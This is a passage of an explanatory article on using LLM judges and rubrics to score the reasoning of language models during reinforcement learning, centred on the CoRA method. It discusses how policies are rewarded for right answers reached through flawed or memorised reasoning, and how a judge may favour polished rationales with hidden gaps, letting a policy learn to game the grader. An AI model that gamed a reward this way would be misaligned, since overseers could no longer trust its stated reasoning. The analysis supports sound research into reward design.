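# Rubric-scored rationale support as a reinforcement-learning reward, and why judges credit plausible but incomplete reasoning

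## Rewarding a model for its reasoning as well as its answer

Rubric-scored rationale support is a kind of reward for training language models. A model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. A second model, the judge, scores that reasoning against a list of written criteria, and the reward combines this score with a check on whether the answer is right. The aim is to train a model whose written reasoning supports its conclusions. But a judge can give high scores to reasoning that reads well and leaves out something the conclusion needs.

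The *rationale* is the written reasoning a model gives with its answer. The *committed answer* is the model's final answer, right or wrong, and the *gold answer* is the one the dataset records as correct.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a repeated loop. The model being trained, called the *policy*, receives a question and samples several responses, which differ because sampling involves chance. A reward function gives each response a numerical score. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring responses less likely. The policy isn't given worked solutions to copy, so training doesn't directly encourage any quality that the score doesn't measure.

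Much of the work on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same question. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of response i is

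$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The update pushes the first three up and the last one down. (As *OR Else* (2026) points out, conventions for the standard deviation vary. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would give +0.5 and −1.5.)

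If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Rare outcomes get the strongest updates. With two right and two wrong, the advantages would be only +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect of dividing by the standard deviation among the algorithm's biases. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it, so good and bad sentences in that response are reinforced or discouraged together.

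### What an answer check misses

The simplest reward compares the model's final answer with the gold answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match. Researchers call training on such automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Its big advantage is that a fixed rule is hard to game. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to RLVR, because developers can train for longer and on more data when the policy has no lenient grader to exploit.

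But the check ignores everything before the answer. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is a swallow. The base model and a model trained for correctness both choose the swallow with near-total confidence, but both also claim in their reasoning that bats lay eggs, which is false because bats are mammals that bear live young. An answer check still gives these responses full marks, and if they score above their group's average, the update makes the false claim more likely along with the answer. The response from the paper's own method instead supports the choice by linking the swallow to hatched offspring.

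That example was hand-picked, so it shows only that this happens. How often depends partly on the question format. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward "spurious" when the policy picks the correct option despite flawed reasoning. The probability of a spurious reward is the chance that the reasoning is flawed times the chance that flawed reasoning still leads to the right option. If a policy reasons badly on 40% of questions and guesses blindly among four options on those, 10% of all its responses earn a spurious reward. With ten options, 4% would.

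Real policies can often beat blind guessing by ruling out a silly option without knowing the subject. Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting questions down to the correct option and one wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B reached 53.2% accuracy after training when they kept the wrong option the model was most likely to choose, and 49.4% when they kept the one it was least likely to choose. The gap was wider for Qwen2-7B, which reached 47.0% and 39.9%. Xiong and colleagues train and test entirely on multiple-choice questions, so spurious rewards are a problem for their baseline.

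Right answers with unsound derivations also occur in open-ended mathematics. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators search for them in the output of a small model trained on answer checks alone. They sorted the cases into six types. The most frequent was neglect of a precondition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Another was numerical luck, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In a third type, the "miracle step", the working goes wrong and the correct expression then appears without explanation.

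They think the model produces miracle steps because it can often reach the answer without reasoning. They had it answer without any working and examined its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems where it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect memorisation from earlier training, though they grant that other causes may contribute. A reward that checks only the answer gives recall the same credit as derivation.

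Larger models also produced unsound solutions, but less often. On 32 questions, GPT-5 in its thinking mode had 4 unsound solutions out of 29, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 8 out of 27, and o4-mini had 12 out of 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which their small baseline model had reached every correct answer through unsound reasoning, and because all the models date from 2025.

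More training on answers does not reliably fix the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with an answer-only reward. To measure whether a rationale is sufficient, they delete any explicit statement of the answer from it, then ask a separate model to answer twice, once from the rationale alone and once with the question as well. The rationale counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. This test is lenient, since a rationale can pass with steps missing, but sufficiency still fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. They hypothesize that the policy can solve many of these tasks without reasoning in words, so accuracy can rise even though the reward does not incentivize better rationales. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reason about images,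 where answer-only training raised accuracy by adding right answers that the reasoning did not support.

If the answer is right, the quality of the reasoning may matter little to a user who wants only the answer to a question like those in training. Xiong and colleagues are concerned with users who decide whether to trust an answer by reading the explanation and noticing how sure the model seems. They cite studies of human reliance on AI in which explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong responses. A false or empty rationale harms these users even if the model is usually right, because it looks the same when the model is wrong.

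### Judges and rubrics

No simple rule can check whether reasoning supports an answer, so someone has to read it. A training run produces thousands of responses, too many for people to read, and the usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model told in its prompt what to grade and how. This practice spread after the release of GPT-4. LLM judges agree with people fairly well on many tasks, but they have known biases, such as favoring longer responses and their own writing.

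A *rubric* narrows the judge's task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it as a structured set of criteria for different levels of performance on several dimensions. The judge scores each criterion separately, and a weighted sum combines the scores into one reward. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has two essential criteria with weight 1.0 each and an optional one with weight 0.3. A response that meets one essential criterion and the optional one scores 1.3 out of 2.3, or 0.57.

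Rubric-based rewards developed gradually across several papers. Wolfe describes how judge prompts slowly grew more detailed until they became rubrics. Shan and Shao trace the training methods back to Constitutional AI (2022), which used written principles to guide a model's feedback on responses, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned natural-language rules into rewards for safety training. Rubrics for expert subjects were first used in tests. HealthBench, for example, grades medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote for each one.

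Rubrics moved from testing models to training them in 2025, because the existing rewards had limits. Answer checks had worked very well for mathematics and code, but most medical and scientific questions have no answer that a program can match. The standard alternative, a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, needs many comparisons and tends to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed rubrics as a middle ground between the two. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, a strong model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses per prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. An answer check can be treated as a rubric with a single criterion.

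Their best variant beat training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result deserves more weight because those questions have gold answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded the responses after also giving the rewards in training, so part of the 31% may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly.

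In the same paper, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it missed what the particular question required. Rubrics also worked better when the model writing them had seen a reference answer, so part of a good rubric's value is the information it contains about the answer. In a separate HealthBench experiment, the trained policy scored 35.9% with these rubrics and 32.0% with rubrics written without a reference answer.

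### Scoring support for the committed answer

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two purposes that rubric rewards now serve. They extend training to questions without checkable answers, and they add information about the reasoning where answers can be checked. CoRA uses them for the second purpose. For each response, a judge receives the question, the options, the rationale and the committed answer, and uses criteria such as grounding and coherence to score how well the rationale supports that answer. This rationale-support score, Q, ranges from 0 to 1. The judge does not receive the gold answer, so that it grades only support, and a separate automatic check grades correctness. The reward combines Q, the correctness result and the policy's confidence in its committed answer. Most of the criteria are general, with a couple added for each dataset. CoRA has neither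 question-specific criteria nor a reference answer behind them, both of which helped Gunjal and colleagues.

A toy calculation shows the effect the extra score can have. It uses the blend in *V-Rubrics* (2026), which has fewer parts than CoRA's formula and is a weighted average of the answer check and the rubric score, here with equal weights. The four responses are the same as before, three right and one wrong, but one of the right ones is now assumed to rest on flawed reasoning. The rubric scores below are invented. The wrong answer gets 0.5 throughout.

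| Response | Advantage, answer check only | Judge catches the flaw (sound 0.9, flawed 0.3) | Judge misses it (both 0.9) | Judge prefers the flawed rationale (sound 0.7, flawed 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound reasoning (two responses) | +0.58 | +0.87 | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Right, flawed reasoning | +0.58 | −0.17 | +0.58 | +0.81 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −1.57 | −1.73 | −1.71 |

If the judge catches the flaw, the update discourages the flawed response even though its answer is right, which an answer check could not do. If the judge misses it, the advantages are the same as with the answer check, so running the judge has no benefit for this group.

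The last column is the worrying one because a judge without the gold answer can easily miss what a rationale leaves out. A rationale that skips a case, or never mentions the evidence against its conclusion, can be fluent, orderly and free of false sentences. It may well look better supported than a sound rationale that stops to deal with a complication. Xiong and colleagues call the judge's score a scalable proxy for support rather than a human gold standard, and they name bias and inconsistency in judges as a limitation of their method. Random mistakes by the judge would mostly add noise. But if it regularly prefers the polished rationale with the gap, the flawed response gets the largest positive advantage of the four, and the policy learns to write more like it.

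## What a rationale-support rubric measures

When a model explains its answers, a good response has four properties that are easy to confuse. The table illustrates them with the question of whether 91 is prime.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The committed answer is right. | The model answers that 91 is not prime. |
| Support | The rationale gives adequate reasons for the committed answer. | "91 is 7 × 13, so it has divisors other than 1 and itself." |
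| Plausibility | The rationale convinces a reader. | "91 is odd, and neither 3 nor 5 divides it, so it is prime." |
| Faithfulness | The rationale reflects what produced the answer. | The model cites 7 × 13 and did use that factorization to reach its answer. |

These properties often occur together, but not always. A model may answer from memory that 91 isn't prime and write out 7 × 13 afterwards. The answer is correct, and the rationale is plausible and supports it, but the rationale isn't faithful. If the model's rationale is instead that 91 ends in 1, the answer is still correct but the rationale doesn't support it, since 11 and 31 also end in 1 and are prime.

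Support and correctness are harder to separate in mathematics than elsewhere. Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem means that the rationale has a flaw somewhere. In medicine, a patient's symptoms and test results can support a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Xiong and colleagues cover both situations in CoRA, which uses MathQA (word problems), MedQA (questions from medical licensing exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). A judge that gives a wrong MathQA answer full marks for support has missed a flaw in the rationale, but the same marks might be fair for a wrong MedQA answer.

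### Why a support score is close to a plausibility score

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from interpretability research, which studies why models make particular predictions. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example is a separate text generator that explains a model's decisions. If developers train the generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will sound like human reasoning but may not describe how the model decided. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for instance, a court relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's real grounds.

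They also argue that human judgment can't measure faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't know how the model reached its answer and can only say whether the explanation convinces them. The argument also applies to an LLM judge that reads only the response, since it can't see the policy's internal computation. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale can look supportive under their rubric and still not reflect how the model decided.

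An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the prediction. So a support score could help CoRA's intended users even if it reveals nothing about the model's internal process.

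Support is a stricter standard than plausibility because it depends on whether the reasons are true and adequate, regardless of who finds them convincing. But the judge can rely only on its own reading, so in practice its support score is a plausibility score made stricter by the rubric's checks. How much stricter depends on what those checks cover.

### Where the criteria come from

One of the sources that Xiong and colleagues cite for their criteria is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use "rationale" for a set of snippets from the input, where CoRA's rationales are text that the model writes. To test whether a model relied on its snippets, they delete text and see how the prediction changes. If *m(x)ⱼ* is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer *j* when it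 sees the full input *x*, and *r* is the set of snippets, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 from the full input, 0.30 with the snippets removed, and 0.85 from the snippets alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, a high value, which suggests that the model depended on those snippets. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and this low value is good because it means the snippets alone lead to nearly the same prediction.

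DeYoung and colleagues measure plausibility separately, by comparing a model's snippets with the passages that people marked. The two measures can rank explanations differently. On movie reviews, they compared words selected using the model's attention weights with words selected using LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the input to see how the output changes. The attention-based words matched the human choices better (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the LIME words had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

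The word "sufficiency" can mislead because the formula tests only whether some text is enough for a particular model to repeat its prediction. A badly trained medical model might need only the name of the hospital to do this. A written rationale should be judged on whether it is enough to justify the conclusion.

Other researchers have developed criteria for reasoning that a model writes out in steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort them into four categories:

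- *Groundedness*: the step is true to the question and to any evidence supplied with it.
- *Validity*: the step contains no errors. In practice this usually means that it follows from earlier steps, or at least doesn't contradict them.
- *Coherence*: earlier steps have supplied what this step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42.
- *Utility*: the step contributes to reaching the correct answer.

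In this scheme, leaving out a step makes a rationale less coherent but not necessarily invalid. If a rationale skips its third step, the fourth may still follow from the question and the first two, so a check for errors finds none. But the fourth step follows only if a reader could fill the gap. Some gaps can't be filled because the missing step is false, and these can look the same as gaps a reader could fill.

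Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other criteria. They cite two groups of researchers who annotated the same collection of science explanations but disagreed on whether the step "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary. There is no consensus on how much a rationale may omit, and a judge that required every step would mark down nearly all ordinary reasoning. CoRA prompts the policy for a short chain of thought, so its judge has to tolerate some omissions and decide which ones matter.

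An evaluator may not be equally good at every criterion. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for evaluators on pairs of criteria. On commonsense questions, skill at checking groundedness was only weakly related to skill at checking validity. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labeled errors, evaluators that were better at finding contradictions were usually also better at noticing missing premises. This is mildly encouraging for CoRA, whose judge has to do both. But a correlation across evaluators doesn't show how good they are at either task, and all of them could still find contradictions far more often than missing premises.

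### CoRA's axes and weights

Xiong and colleagues use a rubric with eight *axes*, six general and two that depend on the dataset. The judge gives each axis a category label, which the scoring procedure converts into a number from 0 to 1. The paper describes each axis in only a few words and doesn't give the number for each label.

| Axis | Weight within its group | Share of Q | Closest category in Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme |
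|---|---|---|---|
| Format validity | gate | none | none |
| Task understanding | 0.20 | 0.15 | groundedness |
| Evidence grounding | 0.30 | 0.225 | groundedness |
| Inference coherence | 0.20 | 0.15 | validity and coherence |
| Answer bridge | 0.25 | 0.1875 | coherence of the last step |
| Structure | 0.05 | 0.0375 | none |
| First task-specific axis | 0.50 | 0.125 | varies by dataset |
| Second task-specific axis | 0.50 | 0.125 | varies by dataset |

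The matches in the last column are approximate. Utility is missing because checking it requires the gold answer.

For MathQA, the task-specific axes are computation correctness and quantity setup, meaning whether the rationale sets up the quantities in the problem properly. For MedQA they are medical fact correctness and clinical application, and for OpenBookQA they are science fact correctness and scenario application. The rubric averages the two to get Q_task. The five weighted general axes give Q_gen, and the full score is

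$$Q = 0.75\,Q_{\text{gen}} + 0.25\,Q_{\text{task}} - P$$

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Format validity has no weight because it acts as a gate. If the response has no answer that the program can read, Q is 0 whatever the other axes say.

P is a penalty for severe structural failure or unsupported reasoning. Xiong and colleagues don't publish its size or say exactly what triggers it. Both matter because, apart from the format gate, P is the only part of the formula that could let one serious flaw outweigh everything the rationale does well. A tidy but unsupported rationale could still score highly with a penalty of 0.1, but not with one of 0.8.

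*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework in which a penalty is a criterion with a negative weight. The program adds up the weights of all the criteria a response meets, including penalties, and divides by the total positive weight. Anyone who reads such a rubric can work out how much a given flaw lowers the score.

Their framework also calls the judge separately for each criterion. They cite earlier studies in which judges that scored several qualities together tended to let a good impression of one raise the scores for others. CoRA's judge scores all eight axes from a single prompt. If the same thing happens there, correct arithmetic and neat steps could raise the score for inference coherence, and the eight scores would contain less information than they appear to.

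### What a gap costs in a weighted sum

Consider this multiple-choice question. "For every positive whole number n, n² + n + 41 is (A) always prime, (B) always odd."

One rationale gives the values for n = 1 to 5 as 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71, and concludes with A because all five are prime. That answer is wrong, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41². The rationale's calculations are all correct, but it gives no reason why a pattern in five cases should hold in every case, and no such reason exists. The expression is prime for every n from 1 to 39, so a rationale with 39 correct calculations would look far more thorough and still lead to the wrong answer.

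A complete rationale for B is shorter. The expression n² + n equals n(n + 1), which is the product of two consecutive whole numbers. One of them must be even, so the product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd.

The incomplete rationale would score high on CoRA's rubric. It reflects a correct understanding of the task, sets up the expression correctly, contains no arithmetic errors and presents its steps in order. Suppose the judge notices the leap from five cases to all cases and scores inference coherence 0.5 and every other axis 1. Then Q_gen is 0.90, and Q is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 = 0.925. If the judge scores coherence 0 instead, Q_gen is 0.80 and Q is still 0.85.

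A strict judge might also mark down the answer bridge, because five examples don't establish "always". It might even rate the examples as poor evidence for a claim about every number.

| Marks for the incomplete rationale (all other axes at 1) | Q before any penalty |
|---|---|
| Inference coherence 0.5 | 0.925 |
| Inference coherence 0 | 0.85 |
| Inference coherence and answer bridge 0 | 0.66 |
| Inference coherence, answer bridge and evidence grounding 0 | 0.44 |

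A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. This is reasonable for an essay, where good evidence can partly compensate for clumsy organization. But in a proof, correct arithmetic elsewhere does not make up for a missing step. The arithmetic still raises the sum, and only a large P could keep the score from understating the fatal flaw.

Small judging errors can also eliminate the difference between the two rationales. Task understanding has the same weight in Q as inference coherence, so if a judge gave the complete rationale 0.5 for task understanding, perhaps because the rationale never mentions option A, both rationales would score 0.925. Errors of this size are common with graded criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. It chose the reference label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion for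 factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness. On those four, it was usually within one level of the reference label. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so it doesn't prove that such criteria are more reliable in general.

In this example the answer check marks the answer wrong, because A is incorrect. But the same leap can produce a right answer. A policy could observe that 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71 are all odd and pick B. The answer check gives it full marks, and only Q can distinguish it from the policy that proved the result. If the judge marks down only coherence, the difference is at most 0.15 before any penalty.

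The five values also fit both options equally well, since they are all prime and all odd. A rationale needs something that separates A from B to choose between them, and none of CoRA's axes is dedicated to ruling out the other options.

### Rubrics that look for gaps

Other grading prompts deal with omissions more directly. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of the quality of proofs written by language models, has a judge decide whether a proof is complete without checking whether it is correct overall. Under its prompt, a proof may skip a step that follows without much work, but it is incomplete if it generalizes from a pattern without proving the relevant properties. The five-case argument would fail for that reason. Because the verdict is yes or no, good marks for presentation also can't offset a failure unless someone combines the verdict with other scores.

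*QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to prove difficult theorems. Its graders score proofs from 0 to 7, give "conservative partial credit" for a step that is plausible but under-justified, and must identify what is missing. CoRA's judge returns only a value for each axis, so its output doesn't show whether the judge missed a gap or detected it and gave it little weight.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a rubric closer to CoRA's. Its judge scores mathematical reasoning from 0 to 10 on problem understanding, step coherence, calculation correctness and answer support. Answer support is defined as whether the reasoning justifies the final answer "without unsupported jumps", which is more specific than "answer bridge". This wording may help a judge notice the leap from five cases to all. It doesn't solve dilution, though, because if the four scores are simply added, a rationale with a fatal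 jump can still get full marks on the other three criteria.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which models' medical reasoning was factually accurate but omitted critical steps. It scores completeness as a separate dimension, with described levels from 1 to 5. A response gets 1 if it omits several critical components, such as a diagnosis too dangerous to miss or a reason not to give a drug. It gets 3 if it covers everything critical but leaves out some supporting steps, and 5 if it covers all the reasoning that the case requires and connects it to the conclusion. The rubric specifically identifies failing to use information that distinguishes between competing diagnoses as a source of incompleteness. This is the medical counterpart of listing values that fit both A and B.

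These levels partly settle which omissions matter by separating critical components from supporting ones, but someone still has to identify the critical components in each case. A rubric written for a specific question, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, can list them. CoRA's judge has to infer what a complete rationale would contain and then detect what is missing from a text that may contain no errors.

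### Support without sufficiency

The five prime values provide some support for option A, but not enough. CoRA's single score covers both how much the reasons favor the answer and whether they are enough to establish it. A study of legal reasoning measured the two separately.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They used two existing methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages behind its predictions in ten cases, and a legal expert selected passages from the same cases by hand. A second expert then evaluated all 30 sets of passages without seeing the rest of each case.

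The second expert judged each set of passages on *support* and *sufficiency*. Under the guidelines, a set had support if its passages together favored the finding of a violation, even if necessary information was missing. A set was sufficient if it contained more or less all the information needed to infer a violation. The five prime values would pass this test of support but fail a test of sufficiency.

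Nine of the ten sets of passages that ISR extracted automatically were neither supportive nor sufficient, and the same was true of seven of the ten from MaRC. Many of the passages were broken fragments such as "stated that, based". Yet on a version of the sufficiency measure from *ERASER*, rescaled so that higher is better, MaRC had scored 0.61, against 0.25 for randomly chosen text. That score isn't surprising, because MaRC searches for passages that preserve the classifier's prediction. Together, the two results show that text can be sufficient for a model without being sufficient for a lawyer.

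Namazov and colleagues then asked three LLM judges the same kinds of questions and compared their verdicts with the second expert's. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples | Support, no examples | Support, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
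| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |

The examples were the expert's own verdicts and comments on other cases. Agreement was poor to fair throughout. For every judge, it was higher on sufficiency than on support, though one might expect the opposite if missing information is harder to notice than irrelevant information. This difference is not well established because there were only 30 sets. The 95% interval for the best result, 0.40, runs from 0.05 to 0.71.

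Two features of the study may also have made support look harder to judge than it is. First, the instructions to the LLM judges defined support as a connection between the facts and the relevant article of the European Convention on Human Rights, while the expert had to decide whether the passages favored a violation. A case can involve the right to a fair trial without any sign that a court violated it. The sufficiency instructions matched the expert's more closely. Second, many of the passages were so broken that "insufficient" was an easy verdict. A fluent rationale with one missing step would be a harder test of sufficiency, but the study included none because all its rationales were extracts from case documents.

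People didn't agree perfectly on support either. In an earlier phase, several legal experts labeled individual passages from other cases as supportive or not. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two people, was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the kappas above, because the experts judged single passages and found only 21 of 329 supportive. The LLM judges were open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

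Judges can agree with one another about whether reasons are sufficient and still disagree with an expert, which is another reason for caution. When Namazov and colleagues gave three judge models a polished version of the expert's comments as examples, the models agreed with each other on sufficiency at kappas between 0.48 and 0.87, but with the expert at only 0.19 to 0.27.

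## Keeping the correct answer from the judge

CoRA's judge must assess whether a rationale justifies an answer without access to the correct answer, so Xiong and colleagues give the policy, the judge and the answer check different information.

| Item | Policy | Judge | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | yes | yes | no |
| Background evidence, if any | its prompt has a slot for it | yes | no |
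| Rationale | writes it | yes | no |
| Committed answer | writes it | yes | yes |
| Policy's confidence | produces it | no | no |
| Gold answer | no | no | yes |
| Official solution, official explanation or gold rationale | no | no | no |

The judge during training is GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its prompt includes the dataset's name, an instruction to draw on reliable knowledge of the subject, and a statement that the judge does not have the correct answer. The prompt also sets the judge's reasoning effort to low and instructs it to give one value per axis, with no supporting quotations from the rationale.

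The reward uses the gold answer only in the answer check, where a program compares the option letter on the policy's last line with the gold label.

### The case for hiding it

People often rate a decision by how it turned out, which is called outcome bias. A surgeon's reasonable choice, for example, looks worse after the patient dies. A judge that has the answer key could show a similar bias by scoring a rationale higher because its answer is right, or lower because its answer is wrong.

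In the extreme case, Q would be 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The average of Q and the answer check would then equal the answer check, so the judge would add nothing. A milder bias would also cause harm. In the earlier example with four responses, a judge that caught the flaw in the reasoning behind a right answer scored that rationale 0.3, and the response's advantage was −0.17. If seeing a matching answer led the judge to give 0.8 instead, with the other scores unchanged, the advantage would be +0.46, and the update would reinforce the flawed reasoning.

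A second reason to withhold the correct answer concerns measurement. Xiong and colleagues compare confidence with Q to test whether a model is confident only when its rationale supports its answer. If Q merely repeated correctness, they would be testing whether the model is confident when it is right, which is ordinary calibration and which they already measure separately.

Both reasons are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. A good test would have the same judge score the same rationales with and without the answer key, and would include right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with reasonable support. Xiong and colleagues don't run this comparison or give any judge the answer key, so their case for hiding it rests on argument.

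### How the answer can leak back

The background evidence in the judge's prompt may hint at the correct answer. The slot for this evidence is named "fact1". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenBookQA* lists a field with the same name, which holds the core fact behind each question. Only the shared name suggests that the judge receives this fact for OpenBookQA questions, because Xiong and colleagues don't say what fills the slot.

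If so, the judge gets information that helps identify the correct answer. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers each received a core fact and combined it with a second piece of common knowledge to make a new statement. They then turned the statement into a question with one right option and three wrong ones. For example, the fact that metal conducts heat led to a question about which object would let the most heat through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. Anyone who reads the fact and knows that steel is a metal will choose the spoon.

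Mihaylov and colleagues say the core fact may be viewed as "a partial explanation" for its question. Xiong and colleagues exclude official explanations from the judge's input, and giving the judge the core fact would come close to giving it one.

How much the core fact reveals about the answer is unclear. In the 2018 experiments, it improved accuracy by only 5%. Adding the question writer's second fact brought accuracy to 76%, well below the human level of about 92%. Those experiments used small neural models that combined facts poorly. A current judge can supply the second fact itself, though it may also be able to answer without any help. Mihaylov and colleagues also found that 21% of a sample of 100 questions could be answered without the core fact.

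The policy's prompt has a similar slot, named "fact_block", just before the question. If the same fact fills both slots, the judge's evidence contains nothing that was missing from the policy's prompt.

The rubric can bring the answer's correctness into the judge's score, because some of CoRA's task-specific axes cover truth as well as support. For example, if the rationale for choosing the cotton hat in the heat question is that cotton conducts heat better than steel, a judge that marks this claim false has in effect marked the answer wrong.

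The overlap is largest in mathematics, where a rationale without flaws can't lead to a wrong answer. A judge that scores the MathQA axes accurately is therefore checking the answer, even without the answer key. Q can't be fully independent of correctness, but this isn't necessarily a defect, since false premises are poor support for any conclusion.

A judge that can solve the question can find the correct answer even when it is withheld. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers, which are models that check solutions without a reference answer and reason in writing before giving a verdict. These verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare the solution with it.

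A verifier that isn't given the correct answer works well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, where its own answer is more often wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of verifiers' rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the verifier's own working. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, cites a finding that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

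Hiding the correct answer from the judge may not prevent outcome bias. The judge can still give higher scores to rationales that reach the answer it would choose, and on hard questions that answer is less reliable than the gold one. CoRA's low reasoning setting may make the judge less likely to solve each question first, but the judge returns only values, so there's no written reasoning to check.

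The published averages give a rough idea of how far correctness affects the scores. Before training, Ministral 3 8B answered 79.4% of the MathQA test questions correctly. Llama 3.1 70B, one of three judges used for evaluation, gave its rationales a mean Q of 0.976. Even if every right answer had scored a perfect 1, the wrong ones must have averaged at least

$$\frac{0.976 - 0.794}{1 - 0.794} \approx 0.88$$

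The same calculation gives at least 0.83 with Qwen 3 32B as the judge and at least 0.73 with GPT-OSS 20B. These judges weren't grading by outcome alone, because the wrong answers would then have scored near 0.

These high scores for wrong answers are evidence against leakage, but they also suggest a problem with the judging. Wrong MathQA answers normally come from flawed rationales, so the judges either missed many flaws or recorded them on axes with little weight. Errors in the dataset's gold answers could account for some of the high scores. The calculation is less informative for the other two policies, whose rationales scored lower overall. For Gemma 2 9B, for example, it shows only that wrong answers averaged at least 0.39 to 0.58, depending on the judge.

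### What the judge loses

Showing the judge the gold option letter would add little to CoRA's reward, because the answer check already uses it. The judge also can't use the letter to find gaps in the reasoning behind a right answer. A worked solution might help, because the judge could compare the rationale with it and see what is missing.

A medical example from Gunjal and colleagues shows the difference. A 65 kg man has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer then recommends only about 150 mEq in those four hours, because a rapid full correction could harm him.

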